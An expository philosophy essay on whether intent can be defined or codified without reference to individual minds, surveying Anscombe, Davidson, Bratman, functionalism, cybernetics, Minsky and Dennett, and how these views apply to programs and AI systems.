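# Can intent be defined or codified without reference to individual psychology?

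## What the question asks

Intent is the aim with which someone does something. Criminal courts ask about it before they convict, and programmers ask about it when software does something nobody wanted. Some people think an intent is a state of one person's mind, like her beliefs, desires and plans. Others think we can define intent, or at least write it down for others to apply, without referring to anyone's mind.

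A comparison in Zack Davis's essay *Why didn't you tell him the truth?* illustrates the disagreement. A woman alphabetizes the books on her shelf, and a computer program alphabetizes a list of titles. Davis points out that both do the same core work, which is to compare two items and put them in order. Much else differs. The woman sees the spines, reads the titles and expects to find her books more quickly afterward, while the program stores the letter R as the bit pattern 1010010 and has no such expectation. She will also notice and re-sort the shelf if someone scrambles it while she is out of the room, but if someone shuffles a part of the list that the program has already processed, a typical sorting program won't detect the change and the result may be in the wrong order.

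We can ask what the woman and the sorting program each intend, and what each one's sorting is for. For the woman, one answer seems to cover both questions, since she wants the shelf in order and that is what her sorting is for. For the program, the two questions can have different answers. Nearly everyone will agree that a sorting program is for sorting, but many will say that it intends nothing and merely carries out its programmer's aim. Davis grants that such a program sorts without intent, but argues for a wider sense of "intent" that would cover any behaviour that keeps steering towards a goal.

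### Three uses of "intention"

The ordinary word "intention" covers more than aims. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the starting point for much later work on the subject, distinguishes three uses. A woman who says on Friday that she is going to sort her shelf at the weekend expresses an intention for the future. When she pulls the books out to alphabetize them, alphabetizing is the intention with which she acts. She also pulls them out intentionally, rather than knocking them down by accident with her elbow.

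Intending to do something, doing something intentionally, and acting with a further aim usually go together, but they can occur separately. Someone can intend to review a book she hasn't yet opened, or drum her fingers intentionally for no particular reason. Anscombe also imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009), he poisons them intentionally without intending to harm them.

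Anscombe found it implausible that the word has three different meanings, and she took the temptation to say so as a sign that philosophers understand the concept poorly. But writers who start from different uses can easily talk past each other. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and his co-authors formally define, for AI systems, the intention with which an agent acts, and they tie it to the agent's reasons for its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* instead treats what a client wants from software that nobody has built yet, such as an app that blocks calls from call centres, as an intention for the future. The word "intent" is best kept for the aim with which someone acts.

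### Intent, purpose and intentionality

Purpose is what an act, a thing or a text is for, whether or not anyone has it in mind. A screwdriver is for turning screws, even when its owner intends to open a tin of paint with it. Purpose may also exist where nobody intends anything. A commenter on Davis's essay gave the example of pale skin, which helps the body get vitamin D from sunlight. A pale man doesn't have pale skin because he intends to get more vitamin D. The commenter worried that a definition of intent loose enough to cover every kind of optimization would also cover the skin.

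The word "purpose" is also open to dispute. The philosopher Raymond Turner holds that computer programs must have purposes, and William Rapaport, in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (2019), denies it.

Intentionality, despite the spelling, is a different matter again. It is the property of being about something, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes its connection with ordinary intending as only peripheral. The woman's belief that a title begins with P is about that title, and so is her hope of finding the book later. Both have intentionality and neither is an intention. The root is the Latin *tendere*, and the picture behind the word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality*, is of the mind as a bow that one can aim at different targets. (The logicians' word "intensional", with an s, concerns the meanings of expressions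 and has nothing to do with aims.)

Sentences, pictures and maps are also about things. On a common view, they are about things only because some mind uses them to convey something. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality. On this view, the label "P to R" on the shelf and the titles in the program's memory both have it. A program can therefore be full of symbols about books without this settling whether the program aims at anything.

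### Defining, deciding and recording

To define intent is to say what it is for anyone to intend something. This has proved difficult in computer science. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their book on multiagent systems, called trying to define intent formally the road to hell.

Defining intent is a separate task from deciding what a particular person intended on a particular occasion. If a neighbour's book turns up on a woman's shelf, people decide whether she meant to keep it from what she did, what she says and what she knew at the time. How much weight her own word should carry is a hard question. Anscombe asked why we suppose a man to be the sole authority on his intentions, and whether he can determine them just by saying what they are. But the evidence for an intention is distinct from the intention itself. A doctor infers a headache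 from a patient's words and grimaces without supposing that the headache consists of them. Similarly, a court that infers intent from outward conduct has not shown that intent is itself something outward.

A third task is to codify an intent by stating it in a text or formula that others can apply without asking its author. For example, the intent to sort a list alphabetically can be codified as a rule: the output must contain exactly the items of the input, and no item may stand before one that precedes it in the alphabet. Anyone can check a finished list against this rule. The rule states the content of someone's wish, which is distinct from the wishing itself. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, makes the same distinction. It uses "intent" for the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the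 system is to bring about, and adds that an intent in this sense is not itself an intention.

Their review also helps explain why recording an intent often takes more than copying it out. Say the woman asks a friend to alphabetize her shelf by title and tells him nothing else. Her request leaves three kinds of gap, which Ram and colleagues call underconstrained, underexpressed and indeterminate. She owns two copies of one novel and does not care which stands on the left, so their order is underconstrained. She wants her dictionaries kept together at the end nearest her desk but has forgotten to mention it, so that preference is underexpressed. She has never considered whether *The Odyssey* belongs under T or under O, and will find out what she prefers only when the friend holds up the book, so its place is indeterminate. Codifying her intent cannot be mere transcription in this last case,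 because there is nothing in her mind yet to transcribe, and settling the instruction partly forms the intent.

Even a complete text doesn't determine how it is to be used. Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop, which could match it word for word. If the man's purchases differ from his own list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they differ from the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. Turner makes a related point in *Computational Intention* (2020), that a mathematical definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers specifies nothing until an agent takes it as the standard for a program.

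People confuse defining intent with codifying it and draw conclusions about one from the other. A formula can capture exactly what a programmer wanted without showing that intent is something other than a mental state, since the formula may capture the content of such a state. Even if intent is a mental state, it can still be written down, as when a shopping list records what someone intends to buy.

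### What "without psychology" could mean

The demand to leave out psychology is also ambiguous, and a good deal turns on how much has to go.

In the mildest version, a definition of intent need not mention what intending feels like. Davis retells the story of an online player who found a loophole in a game, told teammates not to let the administrators know, and later sincerely protested that nobody could have known it was forbidden. One could reasonably say that this player meant to cheat, even if the player never felt an intention to. But the charge would probably rest on facts about the player's mind, above all the earlier knowledge that the administrators would object, so this account of intent would still need an agent.

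A more demanding version leaves out the mental states of any one individual, and this is closest to the literal wording of the question. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the philosophy of computer science treats intention as a cognitive state outside the computer system. But it also describes how software developers gather the intentions of customers, users and others through surveys, brainstorming and focus groups, and combine them into one structured set. Perhaps no single participant has the whole set in mind. A developer can accept that, and ignore what any participant felt during the focus group, while still holding that there would be no intentions to gather without people.

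The most radical version leaves out the states of all agents. Pale skin is a useful test. Someone who never thought that intent requires a feeling may accept that skin colour serves a purpose but still deny that the skin intends anything, because nothing in it believes or wants. An account of intent with no agent also leaves out experiences and the states of individuals, since only agents have those. But an account can leave out either of these and still require an agent, so an argument that intent needs no consciousness does not show that it needs no mind.

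### Functionalism

Whether a machine's internal states count as psychological depends on what makes a state mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) describes functionalism as the view that a state's mental type depends on its role in a system, meaning its pattern of causes and effects, and not on what the system is made of. The entry's deliberately simple example is pain, the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may fill this role. For a functionalist, if a silicon state filled it in an android, the android would be in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, since anything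 that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. Behaviourism, an older view, holds that a mental state is only a tendency to behave in some way. Functionalists instead define a belief together with the other states it works alongside, because a belief has no fixed behaviour of its own. A man who believes it is going to rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet.

A functionalist can therefore hold that a state of a computer is an intention in the full sense if it functions as one. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam put forward an early version of functionalism that modelled the mind on a computer's table of instructions, such as "in this state, on this input, go to that state and produce this output". This does not imply that every program with such a table is a mind. The sorting program seems a poor candidate, since it has no state that functions like a desire for order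 and combines with beliefs about the list to determine the next step. Present AI systems are harder to classify. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as one that acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It records the objection that an AI system's outputs may not reflect any stable inner state that functions as a belief, and it treats the question as largely empirical.

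Someone who rejects functionalism and ties mental states to living brains would not accept any result of such a study as showing that a machine has an intention. A functionalist who found an intention in a machine would count it as part of the machine's psychology, and so not as a case of intent without psychology.

### Four answers

Four positions run through the dispute, and they do not all address the same task.

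On the first view, intent is a state of an individual mind, so the woman at her shelf has intent and the program at most carries out someone else's. A second view locates purpose in the pattern of a system's behaviour, or in the selection process that explains why the system exists. A third, found mainly in law and the philosophy of language, is that what someone intended is the meaning public rules assign to the words or the act. Finally, some computer scientists hold that the formal semantics of a programming language, a mathematical rule that gives every program in the language a meaning, codifies intent exactly enough that nobody has to ask the programmer.

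## The view that intent is a state of an individual mind

Two drivers are coming up to the same turn, and each puts an arm out of the window. One is signalling and the other is stretching. A film of the two arms might show no difference, but only one of the drivers intends to signal. People who think that intent is a mental state build their case on pairs like this. Their argument runs:

1. People can make the same movement with different intents.
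2. When they do, what differs is what each of them believes and wants.
3. So a definition of intent has to mention beliefs and wants.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second. In many real pairs, other things differ too, such as how near each driver is to the turn, and someone could try to explain the difference in intent that way. But we can suppose that both drivers are equally near the turn, that the same highway code applies to both, and that the drivers behind take both outstretched arms as signals. One man would still only be stretching, and it is hard to see what could make that true except some fact about him.

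The close match between the drivers also raises a problem for the second premise. The man who stretched may well have wanted to signal and known that raising his arm would do it. If so, he had the same desire and belief as the other driver, but they weren't why he raised his arm. A list of what each man believed and wanted therefore wouldn't distinguish the two drivers.

### Reasons as causes

The best-known way of filling this gap comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The paper argues that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covers desires, moral views, a sense of duty and passing whims. A woman who turns left at a fork because she wants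 to get to Katmandu has a pro attitude towards getting there and believes that turning left will take her there. Davidson calls this pair her primary reason, and anyone who knows it knows an intention with which she turned.

The same action can have many descriptions, and a reason explains it only under some of them. Davidson gives the example of flipping a switch, turning on the light and, without realizing it, alerting a prowler that he is home. He counts this as a single action. Wanting the light on was his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. The prowler cannot tell from the light alone whether Davidson meant to light the room or to alert him. To tell, he would have to know how Davidson saw the action.

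Davidson then asks what the word "because" adds. A man may want to lose weight and think exercise would help, yet exercise only to please a friend. According to Davidson, to say that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight is to say that the want and the belief caused the exercise. He challenges his opponents to explain the word in some other way. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

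One objection was that causation requires laws, and no strict laws seem to connect reasons with actions. People respond differently to the same threat, for example. Davidson replied that we often know what caused something without knowing the law. Someone who sees a rock go through a window knows why the window broke, even though he can't predict which blows will break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may describe the events in different terms, perhaps neurological or physical.

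Another objection was that people know their own intentions without evidence, whereas they usually need evidence to identify causes. Davidson agreed that we rarely need evidence but denied that we are always right. A woman who poisons Charles might want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and she may be wrong about which desire moved her. If so, her intent is a fact about her that she can sincerely misdescribe.

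### When the causes go astray

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While he is driving, the thought of killing him agitates the man so much that he drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The man wants the inheritance and believes that killing his uncle will get it for him, and this desire and belief together cause him to kill his uncle. But the death is an accident, so although he has the intent to kill his uncle, he doesn't kill him with that intent.

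An example of Davidson's from 1973 shows that this can't be put down to the man's not knowing whom he had hit. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. He knows who is on the rope and what letting go will do, but he never chose to let go.

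Some cases of this type look easier to fix. In one that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a gunman misses his victim by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that for a killing to be intentional, events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning about how it would happen. The gunman expected the bullet to kill the victim and hadn't thought of the pigs, so this killing wouldn't count. Davidson wasn't sure that the proposal would work even for this case, and he thought the climber's case was insurmountable because the fault there lies between the man's thinking and the movement of his hands. He also didn't think it would help to add that the climber must have wanted to loosen his hold, because we would then have to ask how that want made his fingers open.

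By 1978, Davidson held that someone acts with an intention if the right attitudes and beliefs cause the action "in the right way". He had once expected to define the right way without circularity, but by then he had given up.

The climber example damages the argument less than it may seem to, because it doesn't refute the third line, that a definition has to mention beliefs and wants. It shows that a definition can mention them, add that they caused the action, and still count accidents as intended. Davidson called what remained a reduction in ontology (in what exists), not a definition. If he is right, acting with an intent involves only attitudes, beliefs, actions and the relations between them, with no mysterious act of will. But anyone who wants a formula to apply to cases must already understand what "the right way" is. The mental-state view is therefore weaker than its supporters sometimes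 suggest, since its leading version doesn't fully define intent either.

### Pretence, and intents that come to nothing

Pretence seems to support the mental-state view. A boy with a sprained ankle limps across the playground, and a second boy, who wants to get out of games, copies the limp perfectly. The second boy wants the teacher to believe he is hurt and thinks limping will convince her. Without that desire and belief, it is hard to say what makes his limp a pretence.

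Someone who distrusts talk of inner states will reply that the pretender starts running once the teacher leaves. Usually he will. But if she watches him all day, he pretends all day and his movements never show it. We can still say that he *would* have run if she had left. So the example counts against a view that looks only at the movements someone actually makes, but not yet against one that includes what the person would do in other circumstances.

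An intent that nobody acts on leaves even less to observe. Davidson's example is a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it, and perhaps never even deliberated or decided. In 1963 Davidson had held that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" doesn't name a state or a thing of any kind, and only helps to redescribe what someone did in terms of his reasons. He changed his mind because the squirrel house case has no action to redescribe, so he concluded that the intention must be something in its own right.

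He then argued that the same state is present when people do act. Someone writing the word "action" intends, while writing the "a", to write the "c" next. That attitude seems no different from the one the writer had just before starting the word. It would be odd if intending were a real state until the action began and then vanished.

In Davidson's final view, an intention is a judgement that an action is the one to go for, given the reasons for and against it and what one expects to happen. This isn't simply a belief that one will do the thing. A man pressing hard on a page in the hope of making ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten will be legible, but if they are, he made them intentionally. Intending also differs from wanting. Davidson wants to go to London next week but doesn't intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. A want gives him a reason for an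 action, as a candy's sweetness is a reason to eat it, but there may also be reasons against the action, as there are if the candy is poisonous.

### Intentions as plans

Michael Bratman thinks this approach leaves out what intentions are mainly for. We have limited time to deliberate, and we need to coordinate what we do today with what we do tomorrow and with what other people do. So we settle some questions in advance. Sometimes several options look equally attractive, and our wants and beliefs alone don't determine which one we choose. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, concludes that intentions are distinctive states of mind that typically form parts of larger plans.

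His 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, works this out in detail, and Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, summarizes its main claims. An intention controls conduct, whereas a desire only has the potential to influence it. If a woman still intends to go to the library when the time comes, and she is able to go, she goes. She could want to go just as much without intending to, and stay at home. An intention to go also shapes her thinking beforehand. She treats whether to go as settled unless something new comes up, works out how to get there, and stops considering plans that would get in the way.

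Bratman argues that a person's intentions have to be consistent with one another, but their desires don't. Someone who knows they can't both play basketball and finish a paper today can want to do both without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

Bratman distinguishes doing something intentionally from intending to do it. He imagines an ambidextrous player playing two video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target in each. The games are hard, and the player knows they are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Hitting either one earns a reward, so he sensibly tries for both. He hits the first target through skill, and surely does so intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying equally hard at both. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together,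 which is irrational, and he wasn't being irrational. Bratman concludes that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do that very thing.

But the player was certainly aiming at each target. So an intention in Bratman's sense is narrower than an aim, and his theory is best read as an account of what people have settled on doing. Some philosophers doubt that even being settled on doing something requires a separate kind of mental state. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends, against Bratman and other critics, the view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs.

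The distinction between what someone wishes and their wishing it also applies to plans. In a footnote to the 1984 paper, Bratman separates a plan as an abstract structure, which two people can share, from someone's *having* the plan, which is a state of mind and the subject of his theory.

### The chairman and the environment

If intent is a mental state, we would expect people to decide whether someone acted intentionally by working out what was in her mind, and to some extent they do. Malle and Knobe (2001) observe that people ordinarily distinguish a desire from an intention. In their example, Lisa wonders whether her partner wants to propose or has decided to.

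In 2003 Joshua Knobe published an experiment that complicates this picture. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is the same, except that "harm" is changed to "help" throughout. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally.

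The result has held up well. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that retested 28 psychology findings in laboratories around the world, found the same difference among several thousand people. Other researchers have found it in Hindi speakers and in young children.

The result can be read in at least two ways, and the percentages alone don't show which is right. Both chairmen foresee a side effect and don't care about it, and the cases differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. On one reading, people's use of "intentionally" depends partly on a moral judgement, so no description of the chairman's mind will fully account for it. On another, people see a difference between the two minds. The chairman whose side effect is bad goes ahead despite a strong reason not to, which shows that he is willing to do harm, while the other chairman has no such reason to disregard.

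In either case the finding concerns the word "intentionally". When Knobe asked in a later study whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, far fewer people said yes. This fits Bratman's view, from two decades earlier, that our interest in holding people responsible could affect which actions we call intentional without distorting what we say about their states of mind. The harm was never the chairman's aim. So the experiment gives us good reason to doubt that "intentionally", in everyday use, is purely psychological, but much less reason to doubt that intent in the sense of an aim is purely psychological.

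### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe presents a harder problem for the mental-state view, because she agrees that intent depends on the agent but denies that it is an extra item in the agent's mind. Her method is to keep asking "Why?". In her example, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is working the pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says that he is getting water to the house. Asked again, he may say that he means to kill the people inside, who are members of the government. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the result to Russian dolls. Each answer gives a wider description of what is, in a sense, the same action, and the intention is the order in which the descriptions fit inside one another.

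On Anscombe's account, the two drivers differ in the larger action that each raised arm is part of. We don't have to look for an event that happened in one man just before his arm went up and not in the other.

She also argues against treating an intention as a separate inner event. If an intention were something added to behaviour, it could presumably attach to that behaviour under any description. A man chopping vegetables could then be commuting to work if he had the right inner event, which is absurd. The view would also let the poisoner claim that his only intention was to earn his pay. In another argument, she notes that nobody can intend the past. If an intention were just a mental state with some content, like a belief, it wouldn't be obvious why its content should have to concern the future.

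Millgram doesn't find Anscombe's arguments persuasive on their own, and he says that Bratman has read her carefully and remains unmoved. Bratman's kind of intention is a state that directs behaviour, so it can't be ascribed to just any behaviour. It has to fit what the person is doing and the situation he is in. Such intentions are forward-looking because nobody can direct an action that is already over. Anscombe's arguments therefore prove rather little against the mental states Bratman describes. They work better against the idea of an inner push or a silent "I will" before each action.

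The squirrel house is also a problem for her own account, because until the man does something about it, there is no action about which to ask "Why?"

Anscombe denies that intent is an inner event, but her account still depends on the agent's psychology. The answers to "Why?" have to reflect the agent's own understanding of how one thing brings about another. A man who knows that his camera is in the basement can't be going upstairs to get it, whatever he tells us. Someone who doesn't realize he left soap on the chopping board is getting soap in the salad without intending to. What the man at the pump knows and expects matters to Anscombe as much as it does to Davidson.

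### Machines with borrowed aims

If intent is a state of mind, only things with minds can have it. John Searle excludes texts and computers because he holds that they have only derived intentionality, like the label on the woman's shelf. In his best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside get sensible answers in Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it too handles symbols by their shapes.

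An intention has to be about something, as the man's intention to build a squirrel house is about a squirrel house. If everything in a computer is about the world only because its makers and users take it that way, then the computer has no intentions of its own, and any aim we find in it belongs to them.

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines the parallel claim about action, that a machine's agency can only be derived from its designer's. Berkich argues mainly against Lynne Rudder Baker, who held in 1981 that computers can't act. On her account, to intend something is to think with endorsement a thought of the form "I shall do this", which requires a first-person point of view. Oedipus, for example, can demand without absurdity that Laius's killer be found, because he doesn't know that he is the killer. He has plenty of information about the killer, but none of it forces him to think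 "that's me". Baker argued that a computer has only this kind of third-person information.

Berkich finds her standard too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before climbing it would lose time and probably be killed. Davidson's account requires only that the agent have a pro attitude and a belief about what its action will bring about. Berkich argues that this belief can be about the agent even if the agent doesn't think of itself as "I". A machine might have such a belief by representing itself, much as a map can mark the position of the person holding it.

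He also thinks Baker misunderstands programming. She treats a program like a notched disk that steers a wind-up toy car along a route already fixed by whoever cut the notches. But machines can take in information through sensors and change with experience, and some write new programs that nobody predicted. Berkich's example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, and they mapped the ground and chose a route around the obstacles themselves.

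This is a good reply to the claim that a machine's conduct is only an extension of its designer's agency, because probably nobody on Earth intended a rover to pass to the left of a particular rock. It is a weaker reply to Searle, who could accept the account of the sensors and routes and still ask whether the map in the rover's memory is about rocks for the rover or only for the engineers. Berkich himself calls the rovers' planning the crudest sort of forming an intention and says that further argument is needed to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all. Davidson would have wanted that argument too, since he denied beliefs even to animals.

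### What functionalists accept and reject

Functionalists agree with the mental-state view that an intention is a real state of an agent and that someone can have one and never act on it. But they define that state by what it does, so they don't think it requires a particular feeling or brain tissue. A functionalist can agree with Searle that the rulebook alone gives the man in the Chinese room no understanding, and still deny that this settles the matter for every machine, because a system with senses, goals and lasting plans does more than match symbols.

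Núñez's paper gives such a definition, with the slogan that intentions are what intentions do. An agent intends an end if it is disposed to behave in three ways, as long as no reason to reconsider turns up. It sticks to the end, checking its progress and adjusting. It rules out further ends that it believes are incompatible with that one. And it looks for means, intends to take them and, if it can, takes them. The agent doesn't have to say "I shall" to itself. Núñez doesn't claim that this matches everything English speakers call an intention. His definition even allows him to intend that his friends join him for beers on Friday, which isn't up to him.

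Computer scientists have built on the same idea. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) set out a design for practical reasoning by agents with limited resources, which includes fairly direct representations of the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. A functionalist would say that the program has intentions if the contents of the part labelled "intentions" keep the program on course and shape its later planning as Núñez describes, but not because of the label alone.

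The climber is still a problem for functionalists. They can say that an intention guides and monitors an action, and that no intention guided the climber's hands when they loosened. That seems right, but "guides" now has the same role that "in the right way" had in Davidson's account, and functionalists have to explain it without appealing to intention.

Functionalists also disagree with the third line of the argument, or at least with its wording. If we could describe the whole network of causes and effects that links intentions with beliefs, wants, perceptions and movements, we could define all the mental states together by their places in it. David Lewis showed how to write such a definition without using any mental words. The definition would not name a particular person either, but it would still describe states inside an individual agent. To find out what the man on the rope intended,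 we would have to find out which of those states he was in.

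## The view that purpose lies in behaviour or in selection

People have tried to explain purpose without inner experience in two ways. On one account, purpose lies in what a system does now. A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, and an observer can see what it is chasing without asking what it believes or feels. On the other account, purpose lies in the history that explains why the system exists. Anatomists can say that the heart is for pumping blood, for example, although a heart has no beliefs.

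### Feedback

The best-known early behavioural account of purpose is Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to close the gap between how things are and a goal.

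The 1943 paper looks only at what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignores how the object works inside. On its definition, behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. The torpedo's goal would be to hit the ship.

On this definition, many machines have no purpose of their own. A roulette wheel's makers design it to behave randomly. A clock's makers have a purpose in mind, but the clock doesn't move towards any particular final condition. Someone can use a gun to hit a target, but can just as well fire it at random. The torpedo does count as intrinsically purposeful, because seeking the target is part of how it operates.

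The torpedo does this by negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course it is, and it steers to reduce the error. If it is 8 degrees off and each correction halves the error, the error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo overshoots to 12 degrees on the other side, then 18 on the first side, then 27 on the other, and misses. The paper compares this overshooting to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

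Feedback removes one old objection to talk of purposes, that a goal lies in the future and so can't cause anything now. The torpedo's error signal exists now, and that signal moves the rudder.

The authors admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but reply that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose of getting the glass to her mouth and does not command each muscle separately. That may be true, but it is a claim about what happens inside a person, which their method was supposed to leave out.

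### Taylor's criticism

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. The 1943 paper counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever things moved around it. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a tree becomes correlated with the tree.

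Requiring feedback rules out the stone, which gets no signals from the tree. It does less to answer another of Taylor's complaints, that it is hard to identify a lifeless process's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo's movements fit with the goal of hitting the ship, but they fit equally well with the goal of balancing the signals in its sensors, or of blowing itself up next to something large. We probably say its goal is to hit the ship because we know why navies buy torpedoes.

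Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied later that year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was steered by a human being or by mechanical sensors and controls.

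The man on the road can expect the car to follow if he runs left, whoever or whatever is steering, so the difference may matter very little to him. But the example doesn't show that the two cars are alike in every way that matters to purpose. Taylor thought that fundamental questions remained, and he answered with an account that included the agent's beliefs and desires. These need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also observed that people don't have to infer their own purposes from watching their behaviour. If he is right, behaviour is often our evidence for other people's purposes, but having a purpose isn't the same as behaving in a certain way.

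### Minsky's difference-engine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked what something needs besides persistence to have a goal. In *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he compares a ball rolling down a slope with Builder, a program that stacks blocks. The ball seems to try to get around obstacles. Builder seems to want a tower, because it rebuilds the tower whenever someone knocks it down, but it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on other blocks.

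Minsky thought that before we agree that Builder wants a tower, we should check that it contains something like an image or description of one. He called a machine a difference-engine if it holds a description of some outcome and keeps acting until that outcome is achieved.

This departs from the 1943 paper. Two block-stackers might behave identically although only one contained a description of a tower, and we would have to open them up to find out which. But Minsky didn't insist on the point. He noted that the physicist d'Alembert showed how to predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky concluded that asking whether difference-engines "really" want anything is futile, because the distinction exists only in some observer's mind. In his view, we should talk of goals where this gives us simpler descriptions.

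An observer also has to decide what to count as the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) describes goal-directed behaviour as a process that leads from many starting points to the same end. For example, a football that could start anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. We can then no longer tell from its position where it started. That information has to pass to something outside the boundary we have drawn around the agent, so whether we find a goal depends partly on where we draw the boundary. The goal is still real, because once we have settled what the system is, whether it reaches the same end from many starting points is a matter of fact.

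### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett turned the idea that goals simplify prediction into a general account of belief and desire. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and what the thing is made of, as when we work out where a thrown ball will land. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as it should, so we can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing anything about its insides. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we expect a bird to fly away because it has seen the cat and doesn't want to be eaten.

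Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Dennett applied this to chess programs. Saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen is much more practical than tracing what its circuits are doing. By contrast, saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer gives no advantage over knowing that it switches on the heating when the temperature drops.

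Writers disagree about how much this tells us about the chess program. Freire and colleagues hold that the stance is a practical strategy and implies nothing about what the program really is or can do. Dennett's early work leaned that way, but many readers find his later position closer to realism. He compared the self to a centre of gravity, a theorist's fiction that still works well for making predictions. Taking a chair apart won't reveal its centre of gravity, but a claim about where it is can still be right or wrong.

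In the comments on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that if being an agent just means being predictable from the intentional stance, then an AI system's agency can't explain why the stance predicts it so well. He was worried that past success also doesn't show that the prediction will hold in circumstances nobody has yet observed. jbkjr replied that we can demand a description of the system's goals that also holds in new circumstances, but agreed that finding one takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah accepted this. So the stance can define what we mean by calling something an agent, but explaining why it behaves like one requires knowledge of its mechanisms.

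### Davis's tests

Zack Davis, whose comparison of the woman and the sorting program opened this discussion, applies a similar idea to intent. His wider sense of the word, which he calls "algorithmic intent", covers whatever keeps a system steering towards a goal, whether or not the system is aware of it.

Davis is mainly interested in people's hidden motives. Someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 has forgotten to carry the one. She will say "oops" and get it right next time, and we can't predict her mistakes from what she wants. Davis contrasts her with a father who sincerely plans a calm talk with his teenage son but loses control and starts making threats. The father tends to lose control when calm talk isn't getting him his way, so the threats serve a purpose, even if he never consciously chose to make them.

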